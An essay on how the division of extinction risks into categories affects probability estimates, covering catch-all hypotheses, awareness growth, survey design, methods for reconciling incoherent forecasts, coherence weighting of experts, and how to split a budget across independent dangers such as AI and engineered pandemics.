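Broadening a category can add almost nothing to its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance to "extinction caused by AI" this century, then widens the category to "extinction caused by AI or by an exploding star". ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that stellar explosions near enough to strip away much of the ozone layer happen once every 250 to 500 million years, so the chance of one in a century is at most about 1 in 2.5 million. Even if every such explosion killed everyone, the wider category would raise her estimate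 only to 2.00004 percent.

Someone who has an estimate for extinction from AI and wants one for extinction from any cause has to consider how likely the other causes are. Their number alone isn't enough, because ten remote dangers can add less to the total probability than one serious danger.

### When neither category contains the other

Natural threats take many more forms than nuclear war does. Yet humans and their close relatives have lived with natural threats for a very long time, which is good evidence that all of them together are very unlikely to end humanity this century.

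ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival of the genus *Homo* to put the risk from such threats below 1 in 870,000 per year. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for T years is e^(−μT). *Homo* has existed for at least 2 million years. The chance of lasting that long is about 10 percent if the annual risk is 1 in 870,000, but about 1 in 500 million if it is 1 in 100,000. The higher risk is therefore very hard to reconcile with our survival.

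A limit of 1 in 870,000 per year comes to about 0.011 percent per century. It applies to all natural mechanisms combined, including any that scientists haven't discovered, so expanding the list from five mechanisms to fifty would only divide the same 0.011 percent into smaller pieces. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from nuclear weapons alone was 0.074 percent, more than six times as high.

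ÓhÉigeartaigh also relays a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. An eruption that hunter-gatherers living in scattered bands could survive might do more damage to people who depend on global trade for their food. This is a good reason to loosen the limit somewhat, but it depends on how eruptions affect food supplies, not on how broad the label "natural" is.

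### Does detail make a hypothesis less likely?

A more general argument for favouring broad hypotheses is that every added detail is another chance to be wrong. The probabilities of the details multiply, like those of the steps in Carlsmith's estimate, so adding a detail can never make a hypothesis more probable. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that AI causes extinction, half of those extinctions would involve a pathogen, and 30 percent of the ones with a pathogen would happen before 2050. Then the probability that an AI causes extinction using a pathogen before 2050 is 0.3 percent.

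The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory with more content is less probable, just as "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" is less probable than "It will rain on Friday". He still thought scientists should look for theories with a lot of content, which are improbable but can be tested. Forecasting involves a similar trade-off, since "Something terrible will happen eventually" is close to certain but doesn't help anyone decide what to prevent.

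*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that stories are a good way to convey a danger but a bad way to predict the future, because most of them are far too specific to be probable. A category of such stories can still be much more probable than any one of them. For example, forty mutually exclusive stories, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, have a combined probability of 4 percent.

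*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes people who are suspicious of every individual story of an AI catastrophe but keep a general worry about AI. The two attitudes are arithmetically compatible, but whether they are reasonable together depends on why the person doubts the stories. If she doubts one because it requires an implausible virus and another because it requires an implausible computer hack, those doubts don't apply to the rest of the category. But if she doubts them all because she thinks no AI system could ever gain control of enough physical resources, the same doubt applies to stories nobody has told yet, and her general worry should shrink too.

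The same essay also objects to the habit of giving an unprecedented disaster at least a 1 or 5 percent chance because a much smaller disaster has happened before. The objection is sound, because the part-whole rule only requires a broad category to be at least as probable as its most likely part, and that part's probability may be far below 1 percent.

The argument from detail also applies only to comparisons between a hypothesis and the same hypothesis with something added. For example, "Halley's Comet will return in 2061" is almost certain even though it specifies one comet and one year, while "An undiscovered comet will hit the Earth in 2061" is extremely unlikely even though it could come true in vastly more ways.

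### Simplicity and the choice of language

Some theories of reasoning go further and penalise complicated hypotheses of every kind. In algorithmic information theory, the complexity K(h) of a hypothesis h is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that generates its predictions. The prior probability of h is then proportional to

2^(−K(h))

Each extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable.

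A short description can be narrow, so a penalty on longer descriptions does not by itself favour broad categories. "The coin lands heads a thousand times in a row" is short, but it describes only one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The penalty applies to individual hypotheses, and a category's prior is the sum of the priors of all the hypotheses inside it.

A more serious difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language used. A forum post, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, argues that this makes precise estimates of AI catastrophe arbitrary. It contrasts two analogies for advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, while Yudkowsky compares it to an incoming asteroid. Each analogy suggests a language in which some futures are easier to describe than others.

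To see how much this could matter, suppose one theory gives extinction a 50 percent chance and another gives it a 1 percent chance. The first theory is 5 bits shorter than the second in one language and 5 bits longer in another. A difference of 5 bits corresponds to odds of 32 to 1.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of the 50% theory against the 1% theory | 32 to 1 | 1 to 32 |
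| Probability of extinction, averaging the two theories | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, after evidence that favours the 1% theory by 10,000 to 1 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Such disagreements are limited. A program in one language will also run in the other with a translator in front of it, so the two lengths can't differ by more than the length of the translator. But the translator may be long, and a difference of a few bits is enough to raise the estimate from 2.5 to 48.5 percent.

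The last row of the table gives the standard reply that evidence can outweigh the prior. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one theory than on the other. If the evidence is strong enough, the language someone started from hardly matters.

The post's author accepts that, for asteroids, the evidence would bring people with very different initial expectations to nearly the same estimate. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the resulting chance of an impact by one that size in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. The author calls such a probability *canonical*, meaning stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks. For AI, the author argues, the rival theories predict the same history up to now,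 so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and the estimate depends entirely on the prior. New evidence may even push the two camps further apart. If an AI system finds a large number of unknown software flaws, one camp might become more worried and the other less.

A commenter objects by imagining a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. Even without a precedent, they know enough physics to work out what will happen. The commenter says that arguments about AI likewise rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, about which there is plenty of evidence. The author replies that the inhabitants agree about how impacts work, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism.

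That reply doesn't justify the strong conclusion. Evidence can't separate two theories that predict the same observations, but the author assumes that the rival theories of AI do this and doesn't demonstrate it. The author also proposes that rivals agree in advance on an observable warning sign, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring 100 million dollars' worth of computing resources, and on which way it should move their estimates. This remedy suggests that the problem is temporary, because if rivals can agree on such a sign and its implications, evidence can separate their theories, though perhaps too slowly to be useful.

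The post also raises a problem that gets worse as a category gets broader. An existential catastrophe involves a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that the loss is permanent, because humanity might still recover later. Whether humanity goes extinct by 2100, by contrast, will be settled by then. If premature extinction always counts as an existential catastrophe, an existential catastrophe by 2100 is at least as probable as extinction by 2100, but two forecasters are less likely to mean the same thing by it.

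### The cause that nobody has named

"Anything else" is the broadest category, because it excludes only the causes already on the list, and it is also the hardest to estimate. Ord gave unforeseen risks of human origin as much probability as engineered pandemics, while people who saw a shortened fault tree gave the missing causes far too little probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard the inability to list the possible catastrophes as the central limitation of current AI risk analysis. They add that analysts tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem.

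Philosophers of science have the same difficulty with theories that nobody has thought of yet. In 1970, Abner Shimony proposed adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, meaning "none of the above", to any list of theories, but recommended not assigning it a numerical probability. A catch-all makes no predictions, so it is hard to judge how well it fits the evidence.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, show why a list of hypotheses needs a catch-all category. A food inspector thinks that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if a restaurant takes the proper precautions, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all five tests are positive. This result has a probability of 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, if it is careless. Since the result is unlikely even in a careless kitchen, she considers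 a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she gives the three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. But if she had divided 100 percent between her first two hypotheses, the third would have had a probability of zero, and no evidence could have raised it.

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their approach *open-minded Bayesianism*. They give the catch-all some probability but don't specify how much, so people using the approach can compare only the hypotheses they have named. That may be enough for a scientist choosing between theories. A forecaster using this approach could say that AI is twice as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, but couldn't say how likely extinction is. She would do better to give the unnamed causes a range of probabilities. If she gives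 the named causes a combined 6 percent and the unnamed ones between 1 and 4 percent, her total is between 7 and 10 percent.

There may be a basis for such a range. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that people can have evidence about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. Suppose a friend gives you a wrapped book, and you can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry. If your friend loves experimental literature, you have good reason to expect something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows that many successful theories later turned out to be false has a reason to doubt the current ones, even if she can't imagine what will replace them.

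Evidence of this kind exists for extinction. Someone who listed human-made dangers in 1900 would almost certainly have left out nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI, which now dominate such lists. The list is still growing. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a group of leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to research aimed at creating *mirror bacteria*, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They think these bacteria could probably bypass the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

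This record of added dangers is a good reason not to put "anything else" near zero, but it is a poor guide to the exact figure because none of those dangers has caused an extinction. Humanity's survival so far limits the risk from natural threats, including undiscovered ones, to 0.011 percent per century. A forecaster who gives "anything else" 2 percent must therefore attribute almost all of that to things that people might do or build.

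### Making room for a new cause

Suppose a forecaster estimates a 4 percent chance of extinction from AI, 2 percent from an engineered pandemic and 2 percent from anything else. She then learns of a danger she had never considered and estimates its probability at 1 percent. The table shows two ways to include it in her estimates.

| | Before | New cause comes out of "anything else" | New cause adds to the total |
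|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| New cause | not listed | 1% | 1% |
| Anything else | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| **Extinction** | **8%** | **8%** | **9%** |
| **Survival** | **92%** | **92%** | **91%** |

In the middle column, the total stays at 8 percent because "anything else" already included the new cause. She has split that category, and AI is still twice as likely as a pandemic. The philosopher John Earman described this kind of split in 1992 as "shaving off" a new theory from the catch-all.

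The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, argue that when someone becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. In ordinary learning, a person rules out some possibilities and spreads their probability over the rest in proportion to their existing probabilities. Someone who becomes aware of a new possibility should do the reverse, reducing the old probabilities proportionally to make room for it. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the new possibilities.

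If the forecaster's list has no residual category, the rule raises her total for extinction whenever she assigns probability to a newly discovered danger. Suppose she had listed only AI at 4 percent, a pandemic at 2 percent and survival at 94 percent. To give the new cause 1 percent, she has to shrink each of these by a hundredth, to 3.96, 1.98 and 93.06 percent. The ratio of AI to a pandemic is still 2 to 1, but her total for extinction has risen from 6 to 6.94 percent. If she expects to discover more such dangers, she can foresee that her total will rise, so it is too low now. Including a line for "anything else" corrects this in advance. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine.

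Earman worried about the opposite problem, that new discoveries would use up the catch-all's probability. If the catch-all starts at 2 percent and each new cause is assigned half of what remains, the tenth gets only 0.002 percent, merely because it came tenth. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all's probability unspecified. A forecaster who does use a number can avoid it by adding probability back to the catch-all, as in the last column of the table, if the discovery persuades her that more dangers remain to be found.

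Ordinary Bayesian learning guarantees that someone with enough evidence will eventually settle on the true hypothesis, but *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism (2021)* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method does not. An endless supply of false hypotheses, each tailored to fit past evidence, could keep drawing them away from the true one. The proposed repair gives a new hypothesis no credit for fitting evidence that came in before anyone thought of it. Under that rule, the food inspector would have to run more tests before she could favour the contaminated strips so heavily.

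### When should the total rise?

Two examples in Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) help decide between the two columns. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who lives there too. You hear someone singing in the shower, and give Bob and the landlord a 1/2 chance each. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. The chance that the singer is a tenant should go up, for example from 1/2 to 2/3 if you think all three people are equally likely.

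In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The chance of tails should stay at 1/2, divided between the lion and Stonehenge.

In both cases, a category that seemed to have one member turns out to have two. Mahtani points out that the cases have the same formal structure, so a rule based only on structure can't give the right answer in both. The cases differ in where the total came from. Your estimate for "tenant" was your estimate for Bob, so it had to change when you thought of someone else. Your estimate for tails came from the fairness of the coin, and the picture on it is irrelevant. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to these cases by splitting the process into two stages, in which a person first revises her view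 of what the possibilities are and only then extends her probabilities to them.

Natural extinction is like the coin. The long survival of *Homo* limits the total probability whatever the mechanisms are, so the probability of a newly discovered kind of stellar explosion would have to fit under the existing limit. Estimates for human-made dangers are often more like the flat. If a forecaster reached her figure for engineered pandemics by adding up the pathogens she knew about, learning of mirror bacteria should raise both that figure and her total for extinction. If she reached it by asking what biotechnology in general might make possible, the figure may already include mirror bacteria. A residual category of 2 percent can't cover a new danger that she thinks has a 3 percent probability, so her total has to rise unless she lowers another estimate.

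Learning of a new possible cause can change even the 2-to-1 ratio between the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This possibility, which you hadn't considered, makes an affair less likely relative to the two just being warm friends. The new possibility is evidence about the old ones, so their ratio should change. Similarly, learning that a laboratory could build mirror bacteria might convince a forecaster that biotechnology is harder to control than she had assumed. She should then raise her estimate for engineered pandemics relative to her estimate for AI.

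Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, adds that a discovery can undermine the old estimates just by showing that the list behind them was incomplete. In his model, a person has several candidate sets of probabilities and uses the one she trusts most. Even if she only slightly doubts that set, becoming aware of something new can make her switch to one with different ratios. He considers fixed ratios more plausible for minor additions than for discoveries that transform how someone sees the subject.

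## How can estimates made on different divisions be corrected and combined?

A survey designer can limit how much the list of categories influences estimates before anyone answers, and an analyst can correct inconsistent answers afterwards. Improving the questions takes priority because some mistakes can't be detected from the answers.

### Asking better questions

A survey should ask each person about the whole category as well as its parts. Otherwise nobody can check whether the answers agree, which was the problem with the survey of AI researchers. This takes little extra work. Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, found that two additional judgments per question are enough to make use of a forecaster's consistency. But asking both questions doesn't make people reconcile their answers, as Hill found with the search planners.

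Using more than one list also helps. If half the respondents see a single line for "engineered pandemic" and the other half see separate lines for viruses and bacteria, the difference between the groups' totals indicates how much the list affects the estimates. The experiments on lists support this step only indirectly, because they show that lists influence estimates but do not show that averaging over two lists makes the estimates more accurate.

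Every list also needs a line for "anything else", though the car experiment suggests that people will give it too little probability even when warned that the list is incomplete.

The order of the questions matters because people carry figures over from one answer to the next. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016) treats each answer as a mix of the expert's real belief, an equal share for every category, and two anchors from earlier answers. In two sets of data, the bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same screen. Some anchoring remained even when the survey was carefully designed. Randomizing the order for each respondent keeps one sequence from distorting everyone's answers in the same way, but it doesn't remove the anchoring.

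Another option is to ask forecasters for ratios, such as how many times as likely AI is as nuclear war to cause extinction. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites recent work in which probabilities derived from ratios had an advantage over direct estimates. Ratios might suit extinction risks well because a forecaster can say "fifty times" without writing down a tiny percentage.

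### Subtracting the pull towards equal shares

Suppose a forecaster answers five separate questions about the risk of extinction. She gives 6 percent to extinction from any cause, 3 percent to AI, 1.5 percent to an engineered pandemic, 1 percent to nuclear war and 2 percent to anything else. The causes don't overlap, so the last four estimates should add up to 6 percent, but they add up to 7.5 percent.

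The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* blames the pull towards equal shares. In a yes-or-no question the equal share is 1/2, so if λ is the weight on it, each answer is

λ/2 + (1 − λ) × real belief

Every answer then contains the same unwanted amount, λ/2. The sum of the four parts includes it four times and the answer for the whole includes it once, so the gap of 1.5 points is three times λ/2. Therefore λ/2 is 0.5 points and λ is 1 percent. Subtracting 0.5 points from each answer and dividing the result by 0.99 corrects it. The corrected total is 5.56 percent, and the corrected parts add up to it.

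*Interior additivity* means that differences between answers are additive even when the answers themselves are not. On this model, the forecaster should give 4 percent to "AI or an engineered pandemic", 1 point more than she gave to AI alone, and 2 percent to "nuclear war or an engineered pandemic", 1 point more than she gave to nuclear war alone. The pandemic adds the same amount each time because the single and combined answers both include λ/2, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. A few combined questions can therefore test the model. If the pandemic adds 1 point to one category and 3 to another, no single λ fits her answers.

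When people divide 100 percent among the lines of a list, their answers always add up to 100, so the calculation is different. An analyst can estimate λ from two lists of different lengths, as with the two wordings in the replication by Ding and Feldman.

*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes a more common correction, which compares experts' past estimates with the true values. Extinction has no past outcomes to compare with, so a method that needs only the forecaster's current estimates is attractive. But the paper on interior additivity calls the evidence for its correction preliminary, and the method attributes all of the gap between the parts and the whole to one cause. If this forecaster forgot about pathogens when she gave 6 percent to extinction, her total was too low, and the correction lowers it further. The method also fails when the parts sum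 to less than the whole, as they did in the 2022 tournament, because λ would have to be negative.

### Reconciling a total with its parts

Other methods remove the gap without explaining it. *Least-squares reconciliation* finds the consistent set of numbers with the smallest sum of squared changes from the originals. Squaring makes one big change count more than several small ones, so the method spreads the gap evenly. In the example, five numbers share a gap of 1.5 points, so the total rises by 0.3 and each part falls by 0.3.

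Two other methods in the table treat either the total or the parts as correct and adjust the other to match. *Rescaling* keeps the total of 6 percent and multiplies every part by 6/7.5, or 0.8. Adding up the parts leaves them unchanged and replaces the total with their sum, 7.5 percent.

| | Original | Least squares | Parts rescaled | Parts added up | Equal-shares correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
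| AI | 3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3% | 2.53% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.51% |
| Anything else | 2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2% | 1.52% |
| **Extinction** | **6%** | **6.3%** | **6%** | **7.5%** | **5.56%** |

Only the equal-shares correction gives a total outside the range from 6 to 7.5 percent, because it treats every answer as too high.

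Least squares stays closer to the original total than to the sum of the parts only because there are four parts and one total. According to *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023), treating all the numbers equally is appropriate if their errors are about the same size and unrelated to each other. Less reliable numbers should move more. Suppose the forecaster's typical error is twice as large for the total as for each part. Least squares then adjusts each number in proportion to its squared error, so the total moves four times as much as each part and absorbs half the gap. The estimate for extinction becomes 6.75 percent.

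Subtracting the same number of percentage points from every estimate can make some negative when some risks are much smaller than others. Had the forecaster given nuclear war 0.1 percent, the gap would have been 0.6 points, and subtracting a fifth of that, 0.12, would have made the figure for nuclear war negative. The analyst would have to set it to zero, although the forecaster never implied that there was no risk. Rescaling never makes an estimate negative, and it preserves the forecaster's original view that AI is three times as dangerous as nuclear war. It suits people whose estimates tend to be wrong by a factor, such as two or ten, rather than by a fixed number of points. Someone who doubts the total as much as the parts can divide the total by 0.894 and multiply each part by 0.894, which makes the total and the sum of the parts both 6.7 percent.

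The choice of method matters more when the estimates' total is further from 100 percent. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, an imaginary expert gives a 50 percent chance that the next flu pandemic will come in 2019 and a 10 percent chance that it won't. Least squares adds 20 points to each figure, giving 70 and 30 percent. Rescaling multiplies each by 5/3, giving 83 and 17 percent.

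### When experts use different lists

Experts often prefer to divide a subject in their own way. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* warns that forcing them to use a common list could make their estimates less informative, and develops a method that lets each expert keep their own. Least squares can also combine estimates made on different divisions. For example, a biologist might divide extinction into engineered pandemics and everything else, while an AI researcher divides it into AI and everything else.

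| | Biologist | AI researcher | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | (in "everything else") | 2.25% |
| AI | (in "everything else") | 3% | 2.75% |
| Everything else | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
| **Extinction** | **5%** | **6%** | **5.5%** |

Both experts gave "everything else" 3 percent, but the biologist's figure includes AI and the AI researcher's includes pandemics. Adding 3 percent to the estimates for the two named causes, for a total of 8 percent, would therefore count AI and pandemics twice. Instead, the method is to find three numbers, for pandemics, AI and all other causes, that fit the four answers as closely as possible. This changes each answer by a quarter of a percentage point. For example, the reconciled figures for AI and all other causes add up to 3.25 percent, compared with the biologist's 3.

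The reconciled 0.5 percent for other causes is fragile, since it would have been zero if the biologist had given 2 percent to "everything else" instead of 3. People also tend to neglect whatever a list doesn't name, and both experts had very short lists. Asking the experts directly about causes other than AI and pandemics would be wise.

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* tests least squares on estimates from five groups of people. Each person judged 34 events, 24 of them combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B", and different people got different events. Reconciling all the estimates at once takes too much computation, so the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the estimates for small sets of related events. It reconciled the answers of 47 business students in about ten seconds. The table shows the average squared error. Lower is better, and answering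 50 percent to every question would score 0.25.

| Subject of the forecasts | Original answers | Each person made coherent | Plain average | Whole group reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
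| Local housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Reconciling the group's estimates beat the plain average every time, by 3 to 14 percent. The largest gain was for stocks, where it only moved the students from worse than 50-50 guessing to slightly better. A second measure compared the average probability given to events that happened with the average given to events that didn't. On that measure, reconciling the whole group's estimates did worse than correcting each person's separately in four of the five cases. The evidence is therefore stronger for removing inconsistencies than for pooling estimates across people.

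Some ways of averaging experts' probabilities give different results depending on how the outcomes are divided. A popular method called *geometric pooling* multiplies the n experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose one expert gives a 4 percent chance of extinction from AI and 1 percent from a pandemic, another gives 1 percent for AI and 4 percent for a pandemic, and neither sees any other danger, so both put extinction at 5 percent. Geometric pooling on the list {extinction, survival} also gives 5 percent, but on the list {AI, pandemic, survival} it gives each cause about 2 percent and extinction only 4.04 percent. An ordinary average gives 5 percent on both lists. However, *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* notes that geometric pooling has the advantage of giving the group the same answer whether its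 members take in new evidence before or after pooling.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

An analyst can also use inconsistency as a clue to who knows the subject. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed an experiment in which 58 students judged sets of related statements on 60 topics. One set included the claims that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Someone who gives these 60, 30 and 60 percent is 30 points out, and least squares moves each answer by 10 points. The distance between the original and corrected answers, d, is the square root of the summed squared changes, here √(3 × 0.1²) = 0.173. One formula for the person's weight in the group average is

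weight = e^(−βd)

where β sets how harshly to treat inconsistency. With β at 10, this person gets a weight of 0.18, compared with 1 for someone perfectly coherent.

Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4 percent compared with equal weights. In a second task, 2,858 people used statistics about two species of turtle to work out other probabilities, and the reduction was up to 38.0 percent. That task favours the method, since anyone who applies the rules of probability correctly gets the right answer. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports gains of up to 30 percent over simple averaging. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting by credibility did better than reconciliation without weights on almost half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election, from about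 16,000 people.

For the general-knowledge questions, weighting helped more when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer consistently wherever the statements appear, while someone who is guessing can make the numbers fit only if the statements are side by side. Survey designers who put the whole and the parts on one page may therefore get more consistent answers, but consistency will be a poorer sign of knowledge. Consistency on other topics was of little use as a sign of knowledge in that experiment, so people's estimates about pandemics shouldn't get extra weight because their answers about space history were coherent.

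The method can also give too much weight to people who know little. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50 percent to every question. Their answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. When Collins and colleagues weighted coherence very heavily, such people sometimes dominated the result. In an extinction survey, the equivalent is someone who answers zero to every question.

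Weighting by coherence gives low estimates another unearned advantage. Suppose an optimist puts the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent but gives its five causes probabilities that add up to 0.3 percent, while a pessimist's figures are 10 and 11 percent. The optimist's sum is three times the estimate for extinction, but the gap is only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the pessimist. With β at 100, the highest value Collins and colleagues tried, the optimist gets a weight of 0.92 and the pessimist 0.66. Anyone who weights extinction forecasts by coherence should measure the gaps as ratios instead.

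### Should forecasters estimate the parts or the whole?

The case for estimating the parts is strongest when people would otherwise overlook some of them, as the Stanford doctors apparently did with appendicitis. Splitting a subject also lets specialists estimate the dangers they know best. It helps with chains of steps too, because people are bad at multiplying probabilities in their heads. In three experiments, Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) found that people mostly used rough methods based on adding. These methods were surprisingly accurate, but people consistently combined probabilities correctly only when the problem called for addition. A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by estimating each step and multiplying with a calculator, but that doesn't solve the other problems with long chains.

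However, Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, observes that the parts are often harder to forecast precisely than the total. Adding up the parts is safe only if their errors cancel, and in the heart attack study they would not have, because the physicians overestimated all four outcomes. Suppose the estimates for five causes are each typically wrong by half a point. If the errors are unrelated, the sum is typically wrong by 0.5 × √5, or about 1.1 points. If all five estimates are half a point too high, the sum is wrong by 2.5 points. A direct estimate that is typically wrong by 2 points would be worse than the sum in the first case and better in the second.

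It seems best to estimate at the level the evidence covers. The long survival of *Homo* limits how high the total risk of natural extinction could plausibly be, so adding up guesses about volcanoes and exploding stars would make that estimate worse. Asteroids are an exception, because astronomers have tracked most of the large ones. AI and engineered pandemics have no comparable record as whole categories, and most of the relevant knowledge concerns particular mechanisms. That favours estimating the parts, provided that someone then checks the sum against a direct estimate of the whole.

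### Consistent but wrong

*Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) notes that the standard theory of reconciliation assumes the original forecasts are *unbiased*, meaning their errors average to zero. Comiskey argues that this assumption fails for quantities that can't be negative. For example, if the evidence supports a probability of 0.1 percent for some danger, an estimate can be several percentage points too high but at most 0.1 points too low. Reconciliation spreads such errors across the estimates without removing them. If the evidence supported only 1 percent for extinction in the earlier example, then 6, 6.3 and 7.5 percent would all be far too high.

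*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, but the guaranteed gain can be tiny. Here, moving five numbers by 0.3 percentage points each lowers the total squared error by 5 × 0.003², or 0.000045. If humanity survives, that reduction is less than 1 percent of the forecaster's original error.

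Combining more people's estimates doesn't correct a mistake they all make. The Journalist's Resource summarises research on prediction and betting markets, where many people have money at stake. The researchers found a pull towards equal probabilities in all four data sets. In horse racing, for instance, market odds implied a higher chance for long shots when fewer horses were running. Similarly, training an AI model to be consistent doesn't supply facts it lacks.

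Reconciling the estimates also hides their original disagreement, which may be the only visible sign of a problem. A survey that reports the reconciled figure of 6.3 percent should include the original 6 and 7.5 percent as well.

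## Does the grouping of risks affect how money and effort are divided among them?

Suppose a funder gives extinction a 2 percent chance from AI and a 1 percent chance from an engineered pandemic. These probabilities alone don't justify spending twice as much on AI safety as on preventing pandemics, because the value of spending depends on how much an extra dollar would lower the chance of catastrophe. If 10 million dollars could lower the AI risk from 2 to 1.99 percent, or the pandemic risk from 1 to 0.95 percent, the pandemic project would do five times as much good, although the pandemic risk is half as large. If no project could lower the risk from exploding stars, spending on it would be a waste however large the risk was.

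Probability matters more when spending removes a fraction of a risk, since halving a 2 percent risk removes twice as much risk as halving a 1 percent risk. In one special case, the budget should be exactly proportional to the probabilities: when each doubling of spending on a danger removes the same fraction of its original risk, for every danger. If the AI risk is twice the pandemic risk, and AI gets 60 million dollars while pandemics get 30 million, an extra million is proportionally half as big an increase for AI but acts on a risk twice as large, so it does equal good in either place. However, there is no particular reason to expect AI and pandemic risks to respond to money in the same way.

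Alexandrie and Eden (2025) use a more general condition in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* If each extra dollar spent on a risk does less good than the one before, and every risk gets some money, the best division is the one where an extra dollar would do the same good on any risk. Otherwise, moving money to a risk where it would do more good would improve the division.

### When humanity has to survive every danger

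Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best way to divide a budget among independent dangers, any one of which would be an existential catastrophe. Because humanity has to survive all of them, its overall chance is a product:

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

Here sᵢ is the chance of surviving danger i without any spending, and vᵢ is the share of the budget spent on it. The *addressability*, aᵢ, is how much the chance of surviving that danger would rise if the whole budget were spent on it. The model assumes that every dollar spent on a danger raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount, and that the budget is too small to eliminate any danger.

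Humanity's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each catastrophe, so adding a percentage point to a small chance raises the overall chance more than adding it to a large one. In an example from Elga and colleagues, humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent would bring the chance of surviving both to 3.6 percent. Raising the 40 percent to 80 percent would bring it only to 3.2 percent, though the increase is eight times as large.

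The next dollar should therefore go wherever it raises a factor by the largest proportion. That is the danger with the lowest value of

(sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ) / aᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ

Elga and colleagues call this ratio *complacency*. It is low when survival is unlikely or money is very effective. To find the best division:

1. Calculate sᵢ/aᵢ for each danger.
2. Spend on the danger with the lowest figure, which rises as the money goes in.
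3. When it reaches the next-lowest figure, split further spending equally between those two dangers, and bring in others in the same way.
4. Stop when the budget runs out.

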